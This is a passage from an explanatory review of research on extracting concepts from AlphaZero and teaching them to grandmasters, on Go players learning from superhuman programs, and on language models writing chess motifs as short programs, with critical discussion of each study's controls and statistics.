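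However, the formula makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers settled on a $\beta$ of 0.01. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the existing activations shrink by 10 percent, and the added concept vector is only 0.1 percent as long as the original activations. Some of the change in AlphaZero's play could therefore come from the shrinking. The researchers compared the altered network with the unaltered one. A stricter test would also compare it with a network whose activations were shrunk in the same way but had a random vector added. Shrinking alone would not easily explain why the more accurate vectors helped more, so the concept vectors probably do contribute something. The test also covered only labelled themes. Unnamed concepts have no collection of puzzles with known solutions, so the researchers needed another way to show that a vector was useful.

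### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

The researchers used their definition of a concept to filter the candidates, keeping only those that a second system played better after studying. They used the fully trained AlphaZero as the teacher and an earlier version, saved during training, as the student.

For each candidate vector, they looked for prototypes among 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games. They ran the search on each position and kept the position if the preferred line scored at least as high along the vector as a rejected line at every step. They randomly divided these prototypes into a teaching set and a test set. As the student, they used the latest saved version that chose the teacher's top move in fewer than 20 percent of the test positions. Such a student can play chess but hasn't yet learned how to play these positions.

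Teaching consisted of adjusting the student so that its policy matched the teacher's on the teaching set. The measure of mismatch was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{x} \sum_{m} \pi_t(m \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_t(m \mid x)}{\pi_s(m \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_t(m \mid x)$ and $\pi_s(m \mid x)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to move $m$ in position $x$. If the teacher gives two moves 80 and 20 percent and the student gives them 20 and 80, the loss for that position is about 0.83. It reaches 0 when the two policies are equal. The student went through the teaching set 50 times, and the researchers then counted how often it chose the teacher's favourite move in the test positions, which it had never seen.

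A student might improve after lessons from a much stronger player whatever positions were used, so the researchers taught another copy of the student with random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The copy taught with prototypes learned to handle the concept's test positions considerably faster. In the published examples, after 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

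The student taught with prototypes also did better on random positions than the student taught with random positions. If the prototypes taught one specific idea, the benefit should be largest where that idea applies and small elsewhere. A general benefit suggests that the prototypes are also good training material, perhaps because they are harder or because the best move in them is clearer. They may still teach a specific concept, but faster learning alone doesn't prove that they do.

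A tougher control would replace the concept vector with a random one and select prototypes in the same way. A random vector would have prototypes too. If the five steps of a line were independent coin tosses, the vector would pass all five in one position out of 32, or more than 900 out of 30,000. Schut and colleagues state that teaching with a random vector would lead to no improvement, but they plot a comparison with random positions. Only the random-vector control would show that the lessons work because of the direction itself and not the selection procedure.

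This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers link the figure to their rule for choosing a student, which suggests that many candidates failed because no suitable version of AlphaZero disagreed with the teacher often enough. Those candidates may have been teachable but not what the researchers were looking for, either because AlphaZero learned them early in training or because they applied to only one position.

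### New to the games or new to people?

A useful, teachable idea may already be in chess textbooks, so the researchers wanted a measure of novelty that did not depend on anybody's opinion. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then compared the activations.

They started with the rank of each set, which is the number of independent directions it spans. The lists (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie along one line, so together they have rank 1. Adding (0, 1) raises the rank to 2, the maximum for lists of two numbers.

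| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the human games, about 5 percent more. At layer 23, in the part of the network that produces the policy, they span 227 more. Layers 20 and 21, which lead to the value output, show almost no difference. The researchers treated the number of directions, or rank, as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts. They took these results as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain some concepts that human games lack, so they searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

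The arithmetic guarantees that at least 412 directions at layer 19 occur in the AlphaZero sample but not in the human one. None of them has to be a concept, because rank counts every independent direction, whether or not it relates to good play. The human sample may also span some directions that the AlphaZero sample lacks, so the arithmetic doesn't show that the human games are a subset of AlphaZero's.

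The researchers considered whether AlphaZero's positions are merely more varied, and pointed out that these positions have a slightly lower rank at the input, but this only partly answers the question. The input rank is high once most kinds of piece have stood on most squares, in whatever combinations. AlphaZero's games could therefore contain more unusual combinations of pieces without affecting the input rank, and the later layers would respond to them. Those combinations may or may not call for new ideas.

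The filter itself gives each concept vector a score. A technique called singular value decomposition lists the directions that account for most of a set of activations, in order of importance. The researchers made one such list from the human games, $h_1, h_2, \dots$, and one from AlphaZero's games, $a_1, a_2, \dots$. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector $v$ from the first $k$ directions of each list and compared the errors:

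$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i h_i \Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i a_i \Big\|^2$$

(The published formula takes its directions from the wrong part of the decomposition, where each has one entry per position instead of one per activation. The version here uses directions of the right length.)

Suppose, in two dimensions with $k$ = 1, that the main human direction is (1, 0), AlphaZero's main direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the concept vector is (0, 1). The multiple of (1, 0) closest to the concept vector is zero, so the human error is 1. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's direction is 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves an error of 0.36. The novelty score is the human error minus AlphaZero's error, or 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ the researchers tried. They used the same $k$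 for both lists because AlphaZero's games have more directions, and using all of them would favour those games.

The novelty filter removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, the teachability filter would remove 976 and the novelty filter another 6 or 7, leaving 17 or 18.

The novelty score is also the weaker of the two filters, because it is biased towards a positive result. The candidate vectors come from AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions would probably describe them better even if the concept were old. A useful control would be to find vectors for familiar ideas in AlphaZero's games by the same method and see how many pass. If most did, a positive score would be weak evidence that a concept is new.

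Even a perfect comparison of games would measure only what people play, not everything they know. A grandmaster may know a type of sacrifice from books and analysis but rarely get the chance to use it, or may consider it too risky against a strong opponent. Such an idea would be rare in human games but would not belong to M−H. A sample of 17,184 positions is also small compared with everything that people have played and written about chess.

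Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since any complex new idea will be related to familiar ones, such as giving up material or creating a long-term weakness. They argue that an idea can still be new if it applies familiar ones in kinds of position where people would not think of using them. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that AlphaZero has new concepts, because AlphaZero may often be applying human ideas in unfamiliar situations rather than using ideas that people lack.

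A chess blogger goes further in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, published on Lichess, and questions whether a lack of knowledge is the problem at all. In one of the study's puzzles, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. This allows White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The sacrifice leaves White better with the pawn on h6, but Black would be winning if the pawn were still on h7. Every strong player knows that provoking a weakness can be useful. The blogger suspects that people miss the move because they don't calculate far enough to see that the pawn will matter, and that weighing several ideas is often harder than finding them.

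If that is right, the example shows AlphaZero's computing power, which the researchers wanted to exclude. The teachability test offers some evidence against the blogger's view. It compares the policies of student and teacher, which the network produces without any search. After the lessons, the student chose the teacher's move more often in new positions, so the positions must have something in common that a network can learn to recognise. But a network with millions of adjustable connections may recognise patterns that are of no use to a human player. The researchers' study with four grandmasters tested whether people can learn them too.

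### Connecting new concepts to old ones

Neither filter reveals what a vector represents. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not provide a written description". They add that describing any concept in existing words would make it sound familiar, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

As a partial substitute, they suggest relating an unnamed chess concept to concepts that have names. Schut explains this with the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent. Someone who hears that it has to do with cosiness, fun and warmth will still have a rough idea of its meaning.

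The researchers did this with a graph, a network of concepts joined by arrows. They first measured how strongly each concept was present in a sample of positions. For a static concept this is the product of the concept vector and the activations, and for a dynamic one it is the sum of these products along AlphaZero's preferred line. They then tried to predict the presence $s_c$ of a new concept from the presence of the labelled ones:

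$$s_c(x) \approx \sum_{k} \beta_k\, s_k(x)$$

They drew an arrow from a labelled concept to the new concept if the labelled concept's weight $\beta_k$ was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They also made the prediction in the other direction, since one concept may help predict another without the reverse being true. To keep the labelled concepts reliable, they included only human concepts whose vectors had scored above 0.90 in the earlier validation.

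The concept behind the bishop move to g5 was connected with space and with recapturing. The arrow from the new concept to White's space had a positive weight, and the arrow from space to the new concept had a negative one. The researchers suggest that the plan is meant to gain space, which is easier for a player who has little of it. They say the concept is connected with recapturing because the plan may win material back later in the line.

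These explanations are plausible, but they came after the result, and a positive weight from space to the new concept would have been just as easy to explain. The graph is also dense, with 180,609 of 625,681 possible arrows, or 29 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent and no correction for the number of tests, about 31,000 arrows would appear by chance if all the concepts were unrelated. A reader who looks up one concept will find many connections and has to decide which to take seriously.

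Schut reports a test of the graph that also bears on the doubts about teachability. The researchers taught a student one concept, then tested it on five concepts connected to the first and five that weren't. Because some concepts may be easier than others, they subtracted the performance of a student taught with random positions. The students improved significantly more on the connected concepts. The lessons therefore taught something more specific than general chess skill, and the graph's arrows partly indicate what that was. The published results cover only two starting concepts, so they are limited evidence about the typical arrow.

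People put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the queen's move to c1 as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". This description fits many otherwise unrelated plans, and a player who had read only that would not know when to move the queen. None of the tests measured whether the descriptions are faithful, since only the vectors and the prototypes went through the filters.

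### How much of this depends on AlphaZero

Responding to the preprint, Anwar and colleagues welcomed the method as an example of unsupervised discovery but objected that it "appears to be highly specific to AlphaZero". They called for general procedures to translate between human and machine concepts. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues write that their methods could form a framework for finding concepts in other systems, but that they have not explored this.

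Both can be right, because some parts of the procedure would transfer much more easily than others. Comparing activations from preferred and rejected behaviour requires little more than access to a network's internals. Researchers have similarly used contrasting pairs of inputs to find directions in language models, including directions that correlate with whether a statement is true. Finding a sparse vector and comparing ranks are also general mathematical techniques.

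AlphaZero's search is harder to replace. It evaluates thousands of lines and selects one, which provides contrasting examples that nobody has to label. A model that answers questions has no such search tree. Someone could generate several answers and rank them, but the concepts would then depend on who or what did the ranking. The teachability filter needs saved versions of the model from its training and a teacher worth imitating. In chess, results against other players show that AlphaZero is such a teacher. A system for medical diagnosis might pass on its mistakes to a student as efficiently as its insights, and the filter would count both as teachable.

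The novelty score requires a record of human behaviour in the same form as the machine's. Chess has such a record, but few other fields do. A doctor's notes, for instance, are a different kind of data from a diagnostic network's outputs.

So the objection holds for the procedure as a whole, but not for every part of it. For now, outsiders can't easily test how widely it applies, because Google DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, would be a good system on which to repeat the work. Success there would show that the results don't depend on one network, but properly testing the researchers' claim would require a system without a search tree.

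## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested their concepts on four grandmasters, all of whom ranked in the top 0.004 percent of internationally rated players and held or had held a world championship title. They chose players this strong because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn concepts from M−H. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero well because he had worked on the earlier study of its chess knowledge.

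### Three rounds of puzzles

The study had three phases, and the players had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts. In the first phase, they chose a move in each of a set of chess positions without any help. In the second, they saw the same positions with the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred. In the third, they solved new positions involving the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first or third phase, and in every phase they asked the players to describe their thinking in their own words.

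The concepts had no names, and the researchers never told the players which concept a position belonged to. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four positions per concept in each phase, so they had four worked examples to learn each idea from, and the researchers themselves struggled to describe these ideas. Each player had a different set of concepts because nobody knew in advance which ones people could learn, and the researchers wanted to try as many as possible.

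| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). For player 4, the paper reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which is correct only if the missing sixteenth puzzle counts as a failure. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

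### How certain is the gain?

Eleven more correct answers over 13 concepts make an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, which is the figure in the paper. Schut and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.12 and call it statistically significant. A standard error estimates how much an average would typically vary if someone repeated the study with other concepts of the same kind. The usual formula is

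$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of concepts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual changes, a measure of how widely they are spread.

The researchers did not publish the 13 individual changes, but the published numbers limit the possibilities. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, and the changes add up to 11, with eight positive, three zero and two negative. The most even set that fits has five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. For that set, $s$ is 1.14 and the standard error is 0.32. Every other possible set is more spread out and has a larger standard error, so the usual formula cannot produce 0.12.

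The paper's main text doesn't explain where 0.12 comes from, and the preprint gives no standard error. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, a plausible standard error for these data, so someone may have left out the last square root. This is only a guess, and the researchers may have used a different method.

The difference between the two standard errors affects how much confidence the result deserves. With a standard error of 0.12, the gain is seven standard errors from zero, and chance is very unlikely to explain it. With 0.32, it is 2.7 standard errors from zero. A t-test then gives a probability of about 2 percent for a result at least this far from zero if teaching had no effect, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles per concept. This is the best case, and some of the less even sets that fit the published numbers would push the probability above the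 conventional limit of 5 percent. A cruder test looks only at the direction of the changes. The score went up for eight of the ten concepts where it changed, and ten tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that lopsided about 11 percent of the time.

So the players probably improved, but the evidence is much weaker than it looks from the printed standard error. All these calculations also treat the 13 concepts as independent, although they come from only four people. The researchers split each concept's puzzles into two groups only once, for a single player. If the easier puzzles happened to be in the third phase, that player would seem to have learned something. Giving each concept to two players and swapping the groups for the second would have cancelled out the difference in difficulty.

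Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and write that they would need a larger one to draw statistical conclusions.

### A bishop's detour and a queen sacrifice

Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop move to g5 in the most detail. It raised one player's score from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. Chess notation labels the columns of the board a to h from White's left and the rows 1 to 8 from White's side, so g5 is in the second column from the right, just past the middle of the board.

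The player moved the bishop straight to e3, which brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero's full line shows why the bishop goes to g5 first.

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bishop to g5 | Pawn to h6, attacking the bishop |
| 10 | Bishop back to e3 | Castles, which moves the king behind the pawns on that side |
| 11 | Knight takes the knight on d4 | Pawn takes the knight |
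| 12 | Queen takes the pawn | Knight to g4, which clears the way for a bishop to attack the queen |
| 13 | Pawn takes the knight and leaves the queen to be captured | Bishop takes the queen |
| 14 | Bishop takes the bishop | |

After move 10, the position is the same as if White had played the bishop to e3 at once, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. This difference seems unimportant at first. On move 13, White gives up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn. Players conventionally value a queen at 9 points, a knight or bishop at 3 and a pawn at 1, so White gives up 9 points for 7, which looks like a bad trade.

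The pawn on h6 makes it a good one. The pawns in front of a castled king shelter it, and Black weakened that shelter by advancing this pawn. White has no immediate checkmate and continues to bring out pieces, but White is better because Black's king remains vulnerable.

Black can avoid all this by playing differently, but the detour still helps White. The Lichess blogger points out that after the direct bishop move, Black can exchange a pair of knights, move the other knight to h5 and advance the f-pawn, reaching a good position. That advance is less effective with the pawn on h6.

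Another puzzle for the same concept starts with White's queen moving to d2, which threatens nothing. Five moves later, in AlphaZero's line, White pushes a pawn in front of its king to b4, where Black's queen can take it with check. The push gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black, though players learn early not to open lines towards their own king. The grandmaster missed the queen move in the first phase. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called it useful but said that preparing the pawn push was "not natural".

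The researchers describe both solutions as a quiet move that improves White's pieces and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. They admit that it may not be clear what exactly the two positions have in common. This makes the player's two correct answers in the third phase hard to interpret. The player may have recognised the pattern the concept vector represents, or may just have become more willing to consider quiet moves. The players' individual answers might help settle this, but the researchers withheld them for privacy reasons.

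### A concept that did not transfer

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also show a concept that a player failed to learn. AlphaZero's answer is to move a pawn to g4 on move 33 in one position and to a4 on move 18 in another. Both moves take a pawn to the fourth row, but on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game, so a player can't find the second by copying the first. The player has to work out the purpose of the first move and then notice that a different pawn can serve the same purpose elsewhere. The players had four examples and no explanation, so it isn't surprising that they sometimes failed.

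The failure may mean that a network can use the concept but a person can't, that the examples were poor, or that the test puzzles were harder than the ones in the first phase. Schut and colleagues also mention overthinking. A player who has just studied a series of strange solutions might reject a good ordinary move because it looks too simple. Four test puzzles per concept are far too few to tell these explanations apart.

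### What else could have raised the scores

Unlike the experiment with earlier versions of AlphaZero, the human study had no comparison with lessons based on random positions. This is its most serious weakness, because those earlier versions also got better at random positions after studying a concept's prototypes. Grandmasters might also improve generally from studying any of AlphaZero's games.

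The researchers could have added a control without recruiting more grandmasters. They could have taught each player half of their concepts, replaced the other lessons with random AlphaZero positions, and tested them on all the concepts in the third phase. If scores had risen more on the taught concepts, the lessons would have been the likely reason. But with only three or four concepts per player, the comparison would have been very imprecise, and the players had little time for more puzzles.

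Schut and colleagues discuss the possibility of priming, meaning that the first solutions may have taught the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general without teaching them any particular concept. They reply that players at this level routinely search for non-obvious ideas and so are arguably harder to prime than weaker players, though they say the size of the effect is unclear. This reply is reasonable but not very reassuring, because the player who chose the natural bishop move was also world-class and used to looking for surprises, and still missed AlphaZero's answer. Knowing that the puzzles tend to have odd answers would help even players this strong.

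The gains fit this explanation, since player 1 solved nothing at first and improved most, while player 4 had the best starting score and improved least. But they would also fit real learning, and some of the pattern may be luck, since a player who does unusually badly in the first round will tend to do better in the second whatever happens in between.

The scoring creates a related problem, because an answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's, yet the preprint includes puzzles in which several moves are viable. The researchers had filtered out cases where AlphaZero's search found two lines about equally good, but the filter compared the preferred line with one particular rejected line, so a third move could still be nearly as strong. A player could therefore lose a point for a good move in the first phase and gain one in the third by learning which good moves AlphaZero prefers.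 It would have been fairer to measure how much each answer reduced the player's winning chances, since a second-best move would then lose much less credit than a blunder.

The researchers also didn't test the players again weeks or months later, so nobody knows whether they remembered what they had learned or used it in their own games. The players called some ideas "clever" and "something new", which is some evidence of novelty from the people best placed to judge it. But these comments don't show that the players could find the ideas in new positions.

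Schut and colleagues suspect that more time would have led to deeper insights, and they suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. A player who preferred the direct bishop move could then have played it and found out what was wrong with it. Go players have been able to do something similar since 2017.

### What happened to Go players

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game and scored every move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program:

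$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move})$$

If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 percent, the player's move scores 97. A good move that KataGo would not have chosen therefore gets nearly full marks, unlike in the grandmaster study.

Move quality improved comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the move where each game first departed from every earlier game in their database. Players began making these new moves earlier, and the moves got better. Before these programs were available, the new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

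Three tests make it unlikely that the players had only memorised the programs' moves. When the researchers removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that nobody in the database had played before. And it rose for moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. The players may still have learned typical shapes and responses from a program and adapted them to the position, but that is already close to learning a concept.

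It's harder to show that the programs caused the improvement, because the study compares one period with another and other things may have changed around 2017, including how professionals train. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI increased novelty and whether novelty then improved play. *Computers and chess masters*, a paper on AI and elite players, describes a natural experiment. Korean players who were in the army and had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes a causal effect more plausible, though military service may also have left less time for practice.

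The evidence from Go is stronger than the chess study in that it covers far more players, comes from real professional games, and shows an improvement that lasted for years. But it doesn't identify what the players learned. They studied with the programs directly, without anyone extracting concept vectors or selecting prototypes for them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes such programs as ubiquitous in serious study.

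This makes the missing control in the chess study more important. If Go professionals can improve through ordinary study with a superhuman program, grandmasters might too, and an hour with AlphaZero's lines in arbitrary positions might help them as much as an hour with selected prototypes. The four grandmasters' results are compatible with prototypes teaching more, but only a direct comparison could show that they do.

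## Language models that write chess concepts as short programs

The four grandmasters had to learn from examples because AlphaZero's concept vectors come without a description. Language models can describe chess positions fluently, but their descriptions are often wrong. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split chess commentary into single claims and checked them with chess software and experts' annotations. Without access to tools, GPT-5.4 got 22 percent of its claims wrong.

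A short program is easier to check than a sentence. People can argue about whether White has the more active bishop, but a function that counts the squares each bishop can reach always gives the same answer for the same position. Stockfish's programmers wrote such functions by hand. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had language models write up to 1,000 functions that each turn a chess position into a number. One of them scores pawns by how close they are to promotion. Decision trees, which compare one number after another with a threshold, used these numbers to estimate the chance of winning. The best of these predictors chose Stockfish's top move 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent for random moves. Poesia and Sampaio attribute this partly to what language models already know about chess. But a player would struggle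 to learn anything from an explanation made of hundreds of functions.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses a much smaller set of functions to explain why one move is better than another. In its method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), a language model writes functions, called motifs, that are either true or false of a position. The method needs an engine's evaluations but doesn't use its activations.

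### Proposing and filtering

Press and Golubev collected 200,000 positions from strong players' online games and had Stockfish evaluate them. The player to move is ahead by the equivalent of 1.25 to 2.5 pawns in half of the positions, which they call winning, and behind by as much in the other half, which they call losing.

The language model then writes one function per round for 100 rounds, each with a name and a one-sentence description. A program runs the function on the positions and computes the gap

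$$\Delta(f) = P(f \text{ is true} \mid \text{winning}) - P(f \text{ is true} \mid \text{losing})$$

For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a function only if its gap exceeds one point. This threshold is low, but with so many positions it is enough to rule out luck, because chance alone typically moves the gap by about 0.2 points for a function that is true half the time.

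The function also has to differ from those already in the library. BinProp looks at the winning positions where the new function is true and checks how often an older function is true as well. If the share is above 70 percent, BinProp keeps only the function with the larger gap. In one round, the language model proposed a function for a certain kind of surplus in pieces. It was true in 10,870 winning positions, and the player was ahead in material in all of them. Its gap was only 9.7 points, so BinProp rejected it. This rule probably explains why so many of the surviving functions apply only when material is roughly equal.

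After each rejection, the language model receives the reason and some positions where the function failed. The eight models that Press and Golubev tested produced 192 functions in total, from 11 by Kimi-K3 to 44 by GPT-5.5.

To explain a move, BinProp compares positions that follow it with positions that follow a weaker move. A function's fit is the share of the first group where it is true or the share of the second group where it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks the functions by fit multiplied by $\Delta$ and returns the top three.

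### A pawn on d6

Some irrelevant detail will nearly always separate two small groups of positions. Press and Golubev therefore designed a test that penalises reliance on such details. They took 100 positions from master games in which one move keeps a modest advantage and another loses it. Stockfish played out several plausible continuations of each move, giving 12 positions after the best move and 12 after the weaker one. The language model sees four of each, and the test uses the other eight of each.

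The test also includes eight near misses, which the language model never sees. A near miss starts with the best move, but the same player later makes a weaker move and loses the advantage. The resulting board looks much like the good ones.

In one example, the best move captures a pawn on d4, and the weaker move is a queen capture on b5. The statement "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the best move and false after the weaker one, so it separates the two groups. But the pawn is still on d6 in a near miss, where the advantage is gone, so the pawn can't be what made the position good.

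A function's score is the lowest of its three accuracies:

$$\text{score}(f) = \min(a_{\text{best}},\; a_{\text{weaker}},\; a_{\text{near}})$$

If a function is right about every position after the best move and every position after the weaker move but wrong about every near miss, its average accuracy is 67 percent and its score is 0.

### Results for eight models

Press and Golubev compared BinProp with direct prompting, in which the language model sees the same eight boards and immediately writes three functions. Four of the eight models in the comparison are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The other four are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

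| Model | Direct prompting (%) | BinProp (%) | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 4.0 to 10.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 | 20.5 | 10.5 to 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 | 21.4 | −0.4 to 8.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 8.9 to 18.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 14.7 to 21.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 25.4 | 13.2 to 20.6 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 | 29.1 | 21.0 to 27.5 |
| Fable 5 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 22.0 to 31.1 |

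Every model improved, though DeepSeek's gain could be due to chance. Fable 5 had the lowest score with direct prompting and the highest with BinProp. One function it wrote with direct prompting checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. This check fitted the boards the model had seen, but it was also true of every near miss.

BinProp's advantage over direct prompting is clear, but its scores are low in absolute terms. A function that tossed a fair coin for each board would score, on average,

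$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} P(X \ge k)^3 \approx 0.35$$

where $X$ is the number of heads in eight tosses. (The cube is there because all three groups must have at least $k$ right answers for the lowest to reach $k$.) So a function with no chess in it would beat every model in the table. The comparison is a little unfair, because a real concept tends to give similar boards the same answer and so gets a whole group right or wrong together. A function that tossed one coin per group would score only 12.5 percent. But 29.6 percent certainly doesn't mean that Fable 5 correctly explains 30 percent of moves.

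Press and Golubev found separate evidence that the score measures something useful. They drew many sets of ten functions from the four best libraries and used each set to build a simple evaluator of positions. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better, and the correlation between score and agreement was 0.66.

Press and Golubev also calculated that someone who knew the test answers and chose the best function from all eight models for each position would score 66.0 percent, more than double Fable 5's score. They take this as a sign that better selection or better functions could improve the results. They may be right, but the figure is weak evidence because eight models with three functions each give up to 24 candidates per position, and the best of 24 coin-tossing functions would average about 60 percent.

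It isn't clear that the feedback loop contributes much either. In shorter runs with the same computing budget, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored higher when they wrote each function without seeing earlier attempts or results, though GLM-5.2 scored lower. Checking whether a function fits the example boards matters far more. Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8 to 1.6 percent when BinProp dropped this check and ranked functions by their gap alone. Among functions that passed the check, choosing at random worked about as well as BinProp's ranking. The main benefit therefore seems to come from having a stock of general ideas to match against the position, whereas with direct prompting the model has to invent them from eight boards.

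### Other methods and other games

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* also tests two rival methods, both using Fable 5. The method from *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) gives a language model the output of concept probes in a chess network and has it write commentary, which scored 5.1 percent. The method from *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) has a language model turn an engine's lines into a written plan. It scored 2.4 percent, or 2.8 percent with the example boards added. But the test suits BinProp, which directly writes true-or-false functions of a board. Fable 5 first had to translate the other methods' texts into such functions, and a plan about how to answer each reply loses most of its content in the translation.

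Cui and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone play. They gave descriptions to language models solving chess puzzles and had Stockfish evaluate the final positions. Plans based on an engine's moves helped, while a list of concepts such as "fork" or "king safety" usually made little difference. This is a problem for BinProp as a teaching tool, since a player who learns that a position is good because the enemy king is exposed still has to find the next move.

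Press and Golubev applied the same BinProp procedure to other board games, using an engine and position format suited to each. The scores below are averages over the eight models.

| Game | Direct prompting (%) | BinProp (%) | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 8 | 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Go | 15 | 28 | 8 of 8 |
| Draughts (checkers) | 35 | 44 | 7 of 8 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 | 31 | 8 of 8 |

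The exception was Fable 5 in draughts, where its score fell from 35.5 to 24.1 percent.

Press and Golubev also applied the Go functions to AlphaGo's move 37. They compared it with three alternatives and found three functions that were true after move 37 and false after the others. This falls far short of explaining the move. If each function's result after each move were a coin toss, about one function in 16 would fit that pattern, so a library of 35 functions (the size of Opus 5's for Go) would contain about two by chance.

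The same approach can work outside games. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) repeatedly prompted a language model to write the next rule for classifying labelled examples. The rules were competitive with those of the best standard rule-learning methods on tables of data, and much better on text.

### What titled players preferred

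Fifteen titled players, most of them FIDE masters (two ranks below grandmaster), compared explanations from BinProp with explanations from direct prompting. Each question showed two positions and two explanations by the same language model. The players were not told which method had produced which explanation, and chose the one that better explained why a position was good for White or Black.

The 15 players preferred BinProp's explanation to the one from direct prompting in 139 of 232 choices, or 59.9 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the players may have had no real preference. The interval is this wide because the choices were not independent: each player answered many questions, and several players answered the same ones. If all 232 choices had been independent, the interval would have been about 54 to 66 percent. Ten of the 15 players chose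 BinProp more often.

The players often disagreed. Two players answering the same question made the same choice 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. On questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6 percent, but with only 71 choices the interval still included 50 percent. The study measured only which explanation players liked. Unlike the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts, these players didn't have to solve anything using what they had read.

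### Readable, but about what?

BinProp automates more of the work than the AlphaZero study. A language model finds and names each concept, and a program tests it on positions the model has not seen. Each concept is a short function that anyone can read and run on another position. To produce the written explanations, a script records which facts made the function return true, such as a bishop attacking two squares near the king. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites these facts as readable text, and the script checks piece locations and other simple facts again.

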